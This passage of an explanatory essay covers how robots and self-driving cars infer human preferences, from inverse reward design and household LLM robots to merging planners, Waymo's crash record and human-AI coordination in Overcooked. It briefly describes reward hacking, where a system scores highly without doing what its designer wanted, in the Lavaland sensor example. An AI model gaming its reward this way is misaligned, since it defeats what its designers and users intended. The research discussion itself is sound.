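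Keeping the robot from waking the baby requires a different patch, because the reward has no term for noise. Suppose she will sleep for another 30 steps, vacuuming is certain to wake her, and two squares are dirty. Cleaning now instead of after the nap gains about 60 points. If the penalty for waking her is 50, the robot cleans. If the penalty is 1,000, even a 10% chance that she is asleep means an expected loss of 100 points, so the robot stays in its dock whenever it is slightly unsure whether she is awake. To set the penalty, the designer has to decide how much longer the floor should stay dirty to avoid waking the baby. Few parents could say, and their answer would vary with how tired they were.

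The people in the house also drop crumbs, so a robot that could push a door shut would raise its score by keeping the children out of the room.

Researchers call the unintended changes a robot makes on the way to its goal *side effects*. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) explain that designers keep missing side effects because there are far more things a robot should not do than things it should. People also forget these restrictions because their homes already satisfy them. If a vase is intact, for example, they don't think to mention that it should stay that way.

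### The written reward as evidence

One response is to leave the designer's list incomplete and change how the robot interprets it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Russell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) has the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. That evidence is useful only for matters that came up in the settings the designer had in mind.

They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces serves her in those settings:

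$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the setting she had in mind, $\tilde w$ is the list of weights she wrote down, such as 1 for a clean square, and $w^*$ is the list she would have written if she had thought of everything. A run of the robot is $\xi$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts what happened in it, so $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$ is what the run is really worth to her. The expectation averages this over the runs that her written reward would produce. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. This is the noisily rational model again, applied to a person writing a reward instead of a person walking down a corridor. Bayes' rule turns it round:

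$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\, P(w^*)$$

Suppose the designer pictured a room with a rug and no jigsaw. The robot earns 10 points for doing the job if it crosses the rug and 9 if it goes around. If she doesn't mind the robot on the rug, a reward that ignores rugs is worth 10 to her and one that makes the robot avoid them is worth 9. If she does mind, crossing the rug loses 2 points, so the two rewards are worth 8 and 9. With $\beta = 1$ and only these two rewards to choose from, she has a 73% chance of choosing the one that ignores rugs if she doesn't mind and a 27% chance if she does. A robot that initially thought she was equally likely to mind or not, and finds no penalty for rugs in its reward, should be 73% sure that she doesn't mind.

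The result is different for the jigsaw, because the room she pictured didn't have one. In that room, a reward that ignores jigsaws and one that protects them would have produced the same runs, so she was equally likely to write either, whatever she thinks of jigsaws. The robot therefore learns nothing from the missing penalty, and its belief stays at 50%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of rewards that fit the evidence and choose the plan with the best worst-case score across them. Acting on the average reward would ignore the robot's uncertainty about which reward is right. If driving over the jigsaw saves 1 point but might lose 10, the robot drives round it.

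The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which an imaginary designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which she never considered, and the researchers counted how many runs touched it. The robot's sensors can identify lava in the easier versions, but in the harder ones it gets only 50 raw readings per cell. In those harder versions, the researchers derived the written reward from samples of dirt, grass and target only, so its value on lava is arbitrary. Robots that used inverse reward design did substantially better than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots went wrong when the classifier labelled lava as the target. The sorting also made it harder for the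 inverse reward design robots to work out which rewards fitted the evidence and how uncertain to be about them.

Another version tested *reward hacking*, in which a system scores highly without doing what the designer wanted, like the vacuum that keeps emptying its bag. Two sensors give matching readings for every cell of the training map, but on the test map one registers lava as grass and the other as the target. A literal robot can head for the lava, while the cautious robot goes to a target where the two readings match.

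This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things that would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would steer round a giant pot of gold, and in a living room it might never clean a new rug. The researchers also chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random, instead of asking human designers to write them, so the experiment can't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

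Asking the designer more questions is one way to reduce the uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the system ask her to compare possible rewards, choosing the questions whose answers would be most informative. This method substantially outperformed the original in new environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes her job easier by letting her write a separate reward for each environment and combining them all as evidence.

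### An intact vase in a busy room

Both methods still rely on what the designer tells the robot. Shah and colleagues look for evidence in the room, because people were living in it before the robot arrived. In their main example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and doesn't mention the vase in the middle of the room. If people often walk through that room and the vase is still intact, they have probably been taking care to avoid it.

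An intact vase is stronger evidence that people care about it when they have had more chances to break it. Suppose people who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of their crossings, and people who did care would knock it over on one crossing in twenty. After ten crossings, the chance of an intact vase is $0.5^{10}$, or 0.1%, if they don't care and $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, if they do. A robot that started with even odds should then be 99.8% sure that they care, compared with only 66% after a single crossing. A carpet doesn't give this kind of evidence, because it looks the same afterwards whether or not people like walking on it.

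The general method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts $\tau$ that could have led to the present state $s_0$, assuming a noisily rational person with reward weights $\theta$:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The robot looks for the $\theta$ that best explains the room, given any prior belief about $\theta$, and combines it with the reward Alice wrote. Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others in five small grid worlds. The first followed only the written reward. The second was also penalized for any difference from the room's starting state. The third was penalized for cutting off states that would otherwise have stayed reachable, as breaking a vase does.

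| Task | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Do the same with a toy train running | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train in batteries without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
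| Spare a vase that is far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the toy train to stop it moving. In the battery task, the robot that inferred Alice's preferences saw that one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, and concluded that she wanted it to run. It also concluded that she disliked batteries, because both explanations fit the single snapshot it saw. It broke the distant vase because that vase would have been intact whether or not Alice cared about it. When the robot wasn't told where Alice had started, it considered routes she might have taken past the vase, and left the vase intact.

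These worlds are tiny, and the researchers gave the robot a full description of how each one works. The method would also struggle with parts of the living room. A jigsaw left intact for three days on a busy rug is good evidence that people want it there, but laundry may sit in a heap for just as long only because nobody wants to fold it. The robot can't tell the difference unless its model of people includes the effort a task takes. The earring is on the floor by accident, so its position isn't evidence of what anyone wants, and the sleeping baby may have left no trace in the room.

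### What a language model can supply

Much of this inference now looks unnecessary. A large language model has learned from text that people don't want their vases broken or their sleeping babies woken, so a robot could consult the model.

Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, tried this with a small wheeled robot standing in for a vacuum cleaner. The robot sent pictures of a living room to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decided whether to clean without a rule written for any of the situations below. When someone was watching television, the robot waited because of the noise it would make. When the person was looking at a phone instead, it started cleaning. It also waited when a dog was moving around nearby, partly because the noise might frighten the dog.

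This solves much of the original problem. The designer needed a separate patch for the jigsaw, the baby and the earring, but a language model can supply sensible defaults for all of them and for things she never thought of. It can also tell lava from a pot of gold. But nearly every household shares these preferences, and Abbo and colleagues suggest adding the users' own habits and preferences to the prompt. They also observed only a few situations and took no measurements.

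In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them where its user wants them. The user gives a few examples: yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model, a version of GPT-3, summarises the examples as a rule, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applies it to new objects.

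On 96 written scenarios, the model put 45.6% of new objects in the right place using only common sense. Guessing would have scored about 30%, since there were three or four places to choose from on average. The common-sense choices were reasonable, but often not where this particular user wanted things. With the examples and the summary step, the model reached 91.2%, and with a summary written by a person, 97.5%. The real robot put away 85% of 240 objects. The language model chose the right place for every object that the cameras had located, and the failures came from problems with vision and gripping.

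GPT-3 is several generations old, and a current model would probably do better on common sense alone. But however intelligent the model, differences between homes would still limit its accuracy. If 60% of households keep shirts in a drawer and 40% keep them on a shelf, a robot that knows this but nothing about the home it is in will be right at most 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately filled their scenarios with varied preferences, so the 45.6% figure probably understates how well common sense would work in an ordinary home.

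Later work tries to learn the household's rules without asking for examples. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), the robot watches how a user arranges things and combines that with what is already in the room, much as Shah and colleagues proposed. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, point out that the room may already contain mistakes and that a robot has to learn which objects to leave alone. Their system trains a small model for each user and room and calls a language model only when the small model's prediction is uncertain. In their benchmark, the share of objects that the robot should leave unplaced ranges from 3% for a user who likes clutter to 72% for a very selective one. They report better results than earlier systems based on language models, with far fewer language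 model calls. But a language model generated all 30 users, so the results don't show how well the method would work for real people.

Even a perfect record of a household's rules isn't enough to determine what the household wants today. "Leave the jigsaw alone" is a good rule until someone finishes the jigsaw, or until guests are due at six. A parent who normally wants silence during naps may want the vacuum running at four o'clock so that the baby will sleep at night. These facts are true of one home on one afternoon, so general text doesn't contain them, and the robot has to see them or ask. People in the same home may also want different things. *RobotValues* (2026) is a benchmark for household robots faced with such conflicts. *PARAssist* (2026), a framework for ambiguous requests, and *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised handling of objects, also suggest that researchers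 consider the problem open.

### Sharing the housework

A useful home robot must also be able to do the chores once it knows the goal, and robots are still unreliable at them, though they are improving quickly. The robot maker Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, at tasks such as folding towels and making beds (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. A year earlier, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as a robot's planners, leaving out the fine control of its movements. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with multi-step spatial planning and social understanding.

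*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Meta, examines how a person and a robot do housework together. It includes 100,000 household tasks in simulated homes, each with a plain instruction, such as clearing all the dishes from the living room, and a program that checks the result. The goal is therefore about as well defined as a household goal can be, and the remaining difficulty is working with the partner.

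Two language-model agents working together, each with its own controller, took 3,295 simulation steps per task, while a single agent took 2,519. When one model controlled both bodies, they took 2,298. The separate agents lost time because neither had information about the other's intended actions, and they often repeated work or moved things unnecessarily. This is good evidence for Dragan's view that a robot needs a model of its partner, although the agents used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and newer models may coordinate better.

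The researchers then recruited 129 people to do the tasks alone, in pairs or with a robot partner. One person alone needed 3,047 steps, and two people together needed 2,370, or 22% fewer. A person working with a robot run by a large language model needed 4,268. A smaller model, trained on successful examples, reduced this to 3,443, which was still more than one person needed alone, even though the robot did 26% of the work. Chang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the smaller model's faster responses, so some of the larger model's delay came from slow computing rather than poor teamwork.

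## A self-driving car merging among drivers who react to it

In the PARTNR experiments, the person and the robot shared the goal of clearing the dishes. Drivers on a road have their own destinations, and none of them has agreed to help the self-driving car in the next lane. But the car needs their help to change lanes in heavy traffic, because someone has to leave it room.

### Why a car that avoids obstacles may never merge

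A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles first predicts where every nearby vehicle will be over the next few seconds, then looks for a path that stays clear of them all. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, lists the usual predictions: other drivers keep their present speed, follow one of a few known paths, or do anything within fixed limits. None of these predictions depends on what the self-driving car does. As a result, according to Dragan, these cars never get to merge on a highway and get stuck at four-way stops, where drivers have to settle among themselves who goes first.

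Suppose a car is in a lane that is about to end, 12 metres ahead of a driver in the next lane who is going at the same speed. Merging now is worth 10 points to the car, and waiting for her to pass is worth 4. If the gap behind the car is still under 15 metres four seconds after it moves over, the car loses 20 points. An obstacle planner predicts that she will keep her speed and that the gap will stay at 12 metres. Merging therefore scores −10, so the car waits. If the drivers behind her are just as close together, the planner gets the same result each time and the car keeps waiting.

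Replanning made up for a wrong model of the human in the travelling-salesman puzzles, but it doesn't help a car trying to merge. If the car stays in its lane, other drivers have no reason to make room, so it never observes the reaction that would correct its prediction.

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) analysed the same failure in robots that move through crowds and called it the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

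Trautman and Krause found that how precisely a robot predicts each person's path has little to do with whether it freezes in a crowd. Some researchers had tried to make these predictions more precise because small uncertainties grow quickly. If a robot knows a walker's speed only to within half a metre per second, then after four seconds her position is uncertain by two metres in either direction, and the possible positions of a dozen such walkers fill a room. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot 60 centimetres wide, with 50 centimetres between them. The gap on their predicted paths is too narrow, so the robot has to go all the way round them, although either of them would happily move over by ten centimetres.

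Trautman's remedy was to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's, and to favour combinations in which each path bends a little to avoid the others. He tested it in a busy Caltech dining hall, in a study of 488 runs. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, which a car doesn't have, but both planners could use them, so the comparison seems fair.

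### Planning around the driver's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built such reactions into a car's planning. Their method starts offline, with recordings of a person driving in a simulator. They assume that the driver has a reward of the form

$$r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w \cdot \phi(x, u_R, u_H)$$

where $\phi$ measures things that drivers care about, such as speed, staying near the middle of the lane and keeping away from other cars, and $w$ gives each of them a weight. For any choice of weights, the noisily rational model gives the probability of the recorded driving:

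$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x^0, w) = \frac{\exp\big(R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)\big)}{\int \exp\big(R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \tilde{\mathbf{u}}_H)\big)\, d\tilde{\mathbf{u}}_H}$$

Here $x^0$ is the starting state, a bold $\mathbf{u}$ is a sequence of actions over the next few seconds, and $R_H$ is the total of $r_H$ over that time. The researchers choose the weights that make the recording most probable. For example, if the driver often gave up speed to keep her distance, the recording is more probable with a high weight on distance. This method is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it infers the reward that would explain the observed behaviour.

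Once the car is driving, it considers a possible plan $\mathbf{u}_R$ and computes what a driver with this reward would do about it:

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

This is her *best response*: she takes the car's plan as fixed and does the best she can for herself. The car then picks the plan that works out best for it once she has responded:

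$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R)\big)$$

The car carries out only the first step of this plan, looks at what has actually happened, and plans again.

To apply this to the merge, suppose that the driver would like 20 metres of clear road in front of her but dislikes slowing down. If the car moves in $g$ metres ahead of her and she slows by $b$ metres per second, the gap grows by $4b$ metres in four seconds. Let her reward be

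$$R_H = -16b^2 - (20 - g - 4b)^2$$

The first term is the annoyance of slowing down and the second is the discomfort of being too close. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = (20 - g)/8$. With $g = 12$ she slows by 1 metre per second, and the gap grows to 16 metres. The car avoids the penalty, so merging is worth 10 and waiting is worth 4. It therefore merges. But if the car were only 4 metres ahead of her, she would slow by 2 metres per second, the gap would reach only 12 metres, and the car would wait.

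A real plan consists of many steering and pedal movements, and the car can't try every combination. It starts with one plan and improves it little by little, which requires knowing how a small change in the plan would alter her response. Because her reward is at its peak when she responds, its slope there is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\, \partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

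In the example, the second derivatives are −64 and −8, so the answer is −1/8. For each extra metre the car leaves her, she slows by an eighth of a metre per second less.

### What the car did in the simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner on ten experienced drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only its own driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the other condition, the researchers also rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the human driver, but didn't specify how it should produce that effect.

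When the added term rewarded a low human speed, the car merged in front of people, and they slowed down. When it rewarded moving the person to one side, the car straddled two lanes, and people passed it in the third lane. At a junction, where the term rewarded the person crossing first, the car backed up slightly, and significantly more people went ahead. A human driver might back up to wave someone through, but nobody had programmed the car with this signal or any other. It reversed because the model predicted that people would go if they had more room.

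The drivers responded in the predicted direction but less neatly than the simulated driver. The experiment is good evidence that a car can change what people do, but weaker evidence that it should plan this way in traffic, because the researchers rewarded the car for producing these effects. A better test is a car whose objective is simply to arrive sooner. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the method was more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle. In one of the paper's illustrations, the obstacle planner merges behind the human driver, while the new planner merges ahead of her.

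### Edging over to see who is paying attention

The merge in the example works only if the driver is paying attention. If she is looking at her phone and doesn't slow, the gap stays at 12 metres and the car scores −10. If there is a 40% chance of this, merging is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average, and the car should wait.

The car could also edge towards her lane and watch what she does. Suppose that this is safe, lowers the score by 1 point, and always shows whether she is attentive. If she slows, the car merges and scores 9. If she doesn't, it goes back and scores 3. The average is 6.6, well above the 4 points for waiting.

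In principle, a planner that took account of everything it might learn would discover such moves by itself, but that calculation is intractable. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues therefore added a direct reward for learning about the driver:

$$r_R = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

The car's belief about her at step $t$ is $b_t$, and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the car's ordinary goals, such as avoiding collisions, count. In bits, a belief split 60 to 40 has an entropy of 0.97, and certainty has an entropy of 0. If the car starts from that split, a move that shows for certain whether she is attentive or distracted earns 0.97, while a move that both kinds of driver would react to in the same way earns nothing.

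Eight people encountered this car while driving, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. To test whether they were paying attention, the car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into a junction. It judged their attention significantly better than a car that only watched, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones. When a driver didn't react to the nudge, the car went back to its own lane. At the junction, it stopped for distracted drivers and reversed to give them space.

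Probing can also look like courtesy. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the car slowed down and shifted away to find out whether a driver beside it meant to move into its lane. A driver who wanted to merge would then start to do so, revealing her intention. The driver merged sooner as a result, although the car had no reward for helping her.

Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, and they warn that a cautious driver might become more aggressive in response. They also created the distracted driver's reward by manually lowering the weight on avoiding collisions, and told people in advance which kind of driver to be. Real traffic includes drivers who are tired, lost or arguing with their passengers, and it isn't obvious that a car could tell them apart with one nudge.

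### A better way to hand over a mug

The same two-stage calculation works when the person and the robot want the same thing. In the handover study described earlier, the shared reward was the person's comfort, and the robot assumed that she would maximise it only for the present step $t$:

$$u_H^{t*}(u_R^t) = \arg\max_{u_H^t} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

Suppose the robot offers a mug with the handle towards her. Taking the handle causes her 1 unit of discomfort now and 6 later, when she has to twist her wrist to put the mug on a shelf. Taking the body of the mug causes 2 now and 1 later. She takes the handle because it is more comfortable now, and her total discomfort is 7. If the robot turns the mug so that taking the handle causes 3 units now and taking the body causes 1, she takes the body, and her total is 2. The robot hasn't asked her to plan ahead or stopped her from choosing the handle.

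Merging is probably the best case for Dragan's thesis. The robot needs a model of the person because her mistake is predictable. If that model is wrong, she ends up with her wrist at an awkward angle, but the same kind of error on a road can cause a crash.

### When drivers don't respond as the model predicts

The best-response model assumes that the driver knows what the car will do over the next few seconds and doesn't try to change it. Sadigh defends the first assumption by keeping the planning period short, but writes that the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios".

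A driver can exploit a car that gives way, even without malice. In the worked example, slowing down for the merge gives her a reward of −32. Keeping her speed with the car 12 metres in front gives −64, so she slows if she believes the car will merge whatever she does. But if she has noticed that these cars return to their lane whenever nobody slows for them, she can keep her speed and lose nothing. A car that had edged over to test her response would classify her as distracted and give way, as she wanted. The ten drivers in the simulator had little time to learn this, but commuters who meet the same cars every morning would have plenty.

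To represent the other driver's strategy, the planner would have to solve the full game, which has two stable outcomes, like the meeting in the narrow corridor. Best-response planning avoids choosing between them by assuming that the car leads and she follows, which *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a leader–follower game. If she also thinks she is the leader, she and the car both go.

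The full game is also too large to solve while driving. If two drivers each have five options at each of five steps, there are $25^5$, or nearly 10 million, joint sequences of actions, and a third driver raises the number to about 30 billion. Real steering and braking are continuous, and when Sadigh wrote her thesis she knew of no method that could solve the continuous game. Her planner handled one human driver at a time. She thought it was unclear how to even formulate the problem when several human drivers react to one another.

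Drivers also have different rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (2021) found that a spread of possible rewards more accurately reproduced how a person follows the car ahead than a single reward did. Sadigh estimated how far a real driver's reward might lie from the learned one, searched within that range for driving that would make the cars collide, and found some. A model can therefore predict most drivers well and still lead the car into a crash with one who is only slightly unusual.

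The original planner counts the other driver's inconvenience only if it affects the car, so better predictions would not make the car considerate. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* proposes penalising the car for any inconvenience that its behaviour adds for the other driver. In the example, merging 12 metres ahead of her lowers her score by 32 points. Suppose that the car could first speed up and merge 16 metres ahead, which would lower her score by only 8 points but reduce the car's own score from 10 to 8. Without the penalty, the car merges at 12 metres. If it loses a tenth of a point for every point that she loses, the 12-metre merge scores 6.8 and the 16-metre merge 7.2, so it leaves the larger gap. The paper's tests showed the same pattern, and the courtesy term also helped to explain how people drove in recordings of real traffic.

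### Learning reactions from recorded traffic

Later planners often predict a range of likely responses instead of one perfectly calculated response. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) predicts what a driver will do given both the traffic so far and the car's own future plan. It separates the driver's discrete decision, such as whether to yield, from the path she then takes. If there is an 80% chance that she yields in the running example, the expected value of merging is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$, and the car still merges.

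*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) presents a complete planner that generates candidate manoeuvres, predicts how the surrounding road users would react to each, and scores the results for safety, comfort, speed and compliance with traffic rules. The researchers learned the score's weights from human driving because they found many nuances of good driving too hard to write down.

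Recorded traffic can mislead a planner like this about cause and effect. A person often merges because the driver behind has already slowed to let her in. Merging and slowing go together in the recording, so a predictor may learn that merging makes people slow down. A car that acts on this will cut in front of drivers who did not intend to yield. Sadigh's planner is less prone to this mistake because it computes the driver's reaction from a reward function that represents what the driver wants, but it relies on that function being right.

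### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides by far the largest test of how driverless cars interact with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

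Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, although Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that no other major robotaxi company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for the rest of the industry.

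These are excellent safety results, but they don't measure how well the cars understand what people will do. A computer never gets drunk or looks at a phone, and it can watch every direction at once. Those advantages alone could prevent many crashes, even if the car had only a crude model of human behaviour. A car that waited for ever at a four-way stop would also do very well on this measure, much as the Thai eye classifier kept its accuracy by rejecting difficult photographs. Waymo's cars do complete paid trips in busy cities, and they reportedly drive more assertively now, after years of being known for yielding too readily.

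The breakdown by type of crash is more informative:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The low number of intersection crashes suggests that the cars can negotiate with other drivers to some degree. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less and make up about half of the remaining crashes. A driver may hit a car from behind because it braked when she didn't expect it to, which would be the car's failure to predict people. But an inattentive driver can also run into a car that is waiting at a red light. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its totals don't show how many were of each kind.

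The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it provides little evidence about merging at freeway speed. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere in the United States, although the order covered only California. Safety problems had already led the company to halt freeway rides in the state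 once that year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems.

Neither kind of incident was a failed merge. Handling a construction closure mostly requires recognising cones, signs and barriers, so a car could get it wrong however well it predicted other drivers. The traffic break is closer to Dragan's concern. A planner that predicts only movement would treat a patrol car holding back traffic as a slow vehicle with empty road ahead, which it makes sense to overtake. A human driver stays behind because she understands that the officer is giving an order. The video doesn't show whether Waymo's software failed to recognise the police car, or recognised it but failed to infer what the officer wanted.

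## A cooking game in which skill learned alone fails with human partners

A self-driving car has trouble with other drivers partly because they want different things, but AI can also work badly with people who share its goal. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah, Dragan and colleagues (2019) found that a system that has mastered a cooperative game by itself often makes a poor partner for people, even though both players can see everything, know the goal and share one score.

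### Two cooks and five kitchens

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version on a grid. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, but the cooks can't talk to each other.

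The researchers designed most of the kitchens to make coordination hard. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they walk around a loop and block each other unless both go the same way. Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook closer to the ingredients and the other closer to the serving counter. In Forced Coordination, one cook can reach the ingredients and the other can reach the pots, so neither can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the best method is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it, but beginners may not notice this.

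Some of the agents learned by *self-play*, in which a system trains with copies of itself as partners or opponents. Others learned in a population of three agents that practised with one another. For comparison, Carroll and colleagues trained an agent by trial and error with an imitation of a person as its partner. To make the imitation, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a small network to predict what a person would do in each situation, a method called *behaviour cloning*. In most kitchens the new agent had to begin with self-play, because an agent paired with a competent imitation from the start tended to leave all the cooking to its partner.

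The researchers used half of the recordings to build a second imitation person, a test partner that none of these agents had practised with. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the test partner. The agent that had practised with the first imitation did much better with the test partner than they did.

Each of sixty people then played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with an imitation person scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agents ($p = 0.01$) and the population agents ($p < 0.01$), and in some kitchens its teams also outscored pairs of people.

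The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and it depends a little on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including many in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.06$). Removing them makes sense in a study of cooperation, but a robot in a real kitchen will also meet people who watch it or get in its way.

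### Why self-play works for Go

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, although those programs had never practised against a person either. The difference is that these games are competitive. In a two-player *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let $V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the first player's average score when the two players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The first player's safest policy is the one that achieves

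$$v = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, a minimax policy earns at least the game's value $v$ on average against any opponent, and an opponent's mistakes can only raise that score. Self-play pushes a program towards this policy because a copy of the program will exploit any weakness it has. A trained program only approximates the policy, but it doesn't need a model of how people play.

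In a cooperative game, both players maximise the same number:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\,\pi_2} V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

The solution to a cooperative game is a pair of policies, and one of them may be of very little use without the other. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, the human's mistake raises the program's score from an expected 3 points to 7. In the cooperative one, the program tries a joint plan worth 8 points, but the human's mistake leaves it with 1, the worst possible result.

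An agent trained by self-play can do badly with people even when they make no mistakes. Many good joint plans depend on a *convention*, an arbitrary choice that works only if both partners make the same one, such as driving on the right. Suppose that two cooks in Coordination Ring score 100 points if they go round the same way and 20 if they go opposite ways. An agent that always goes clockwise scores 100 with its copy. If it waited to see which way its partner was going, it would lose 5 points and score 95. Self-play removes the habit of waiting, because the copy always goes clockwise and waiting only loses points. But if half of all people go anticlockwise, the agent that always goes clockwise averages 60 with human partners, while one that waits still scores 95.

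The real self-play agents behaved much like this. In Coordination Ring, they kept walking into people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for its partner to serve the soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other one. Two agents that learn together can also invent signals nobody else would understand. Carroll and colleagues mention a pair that trained on the cooperative card game Hanabi and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

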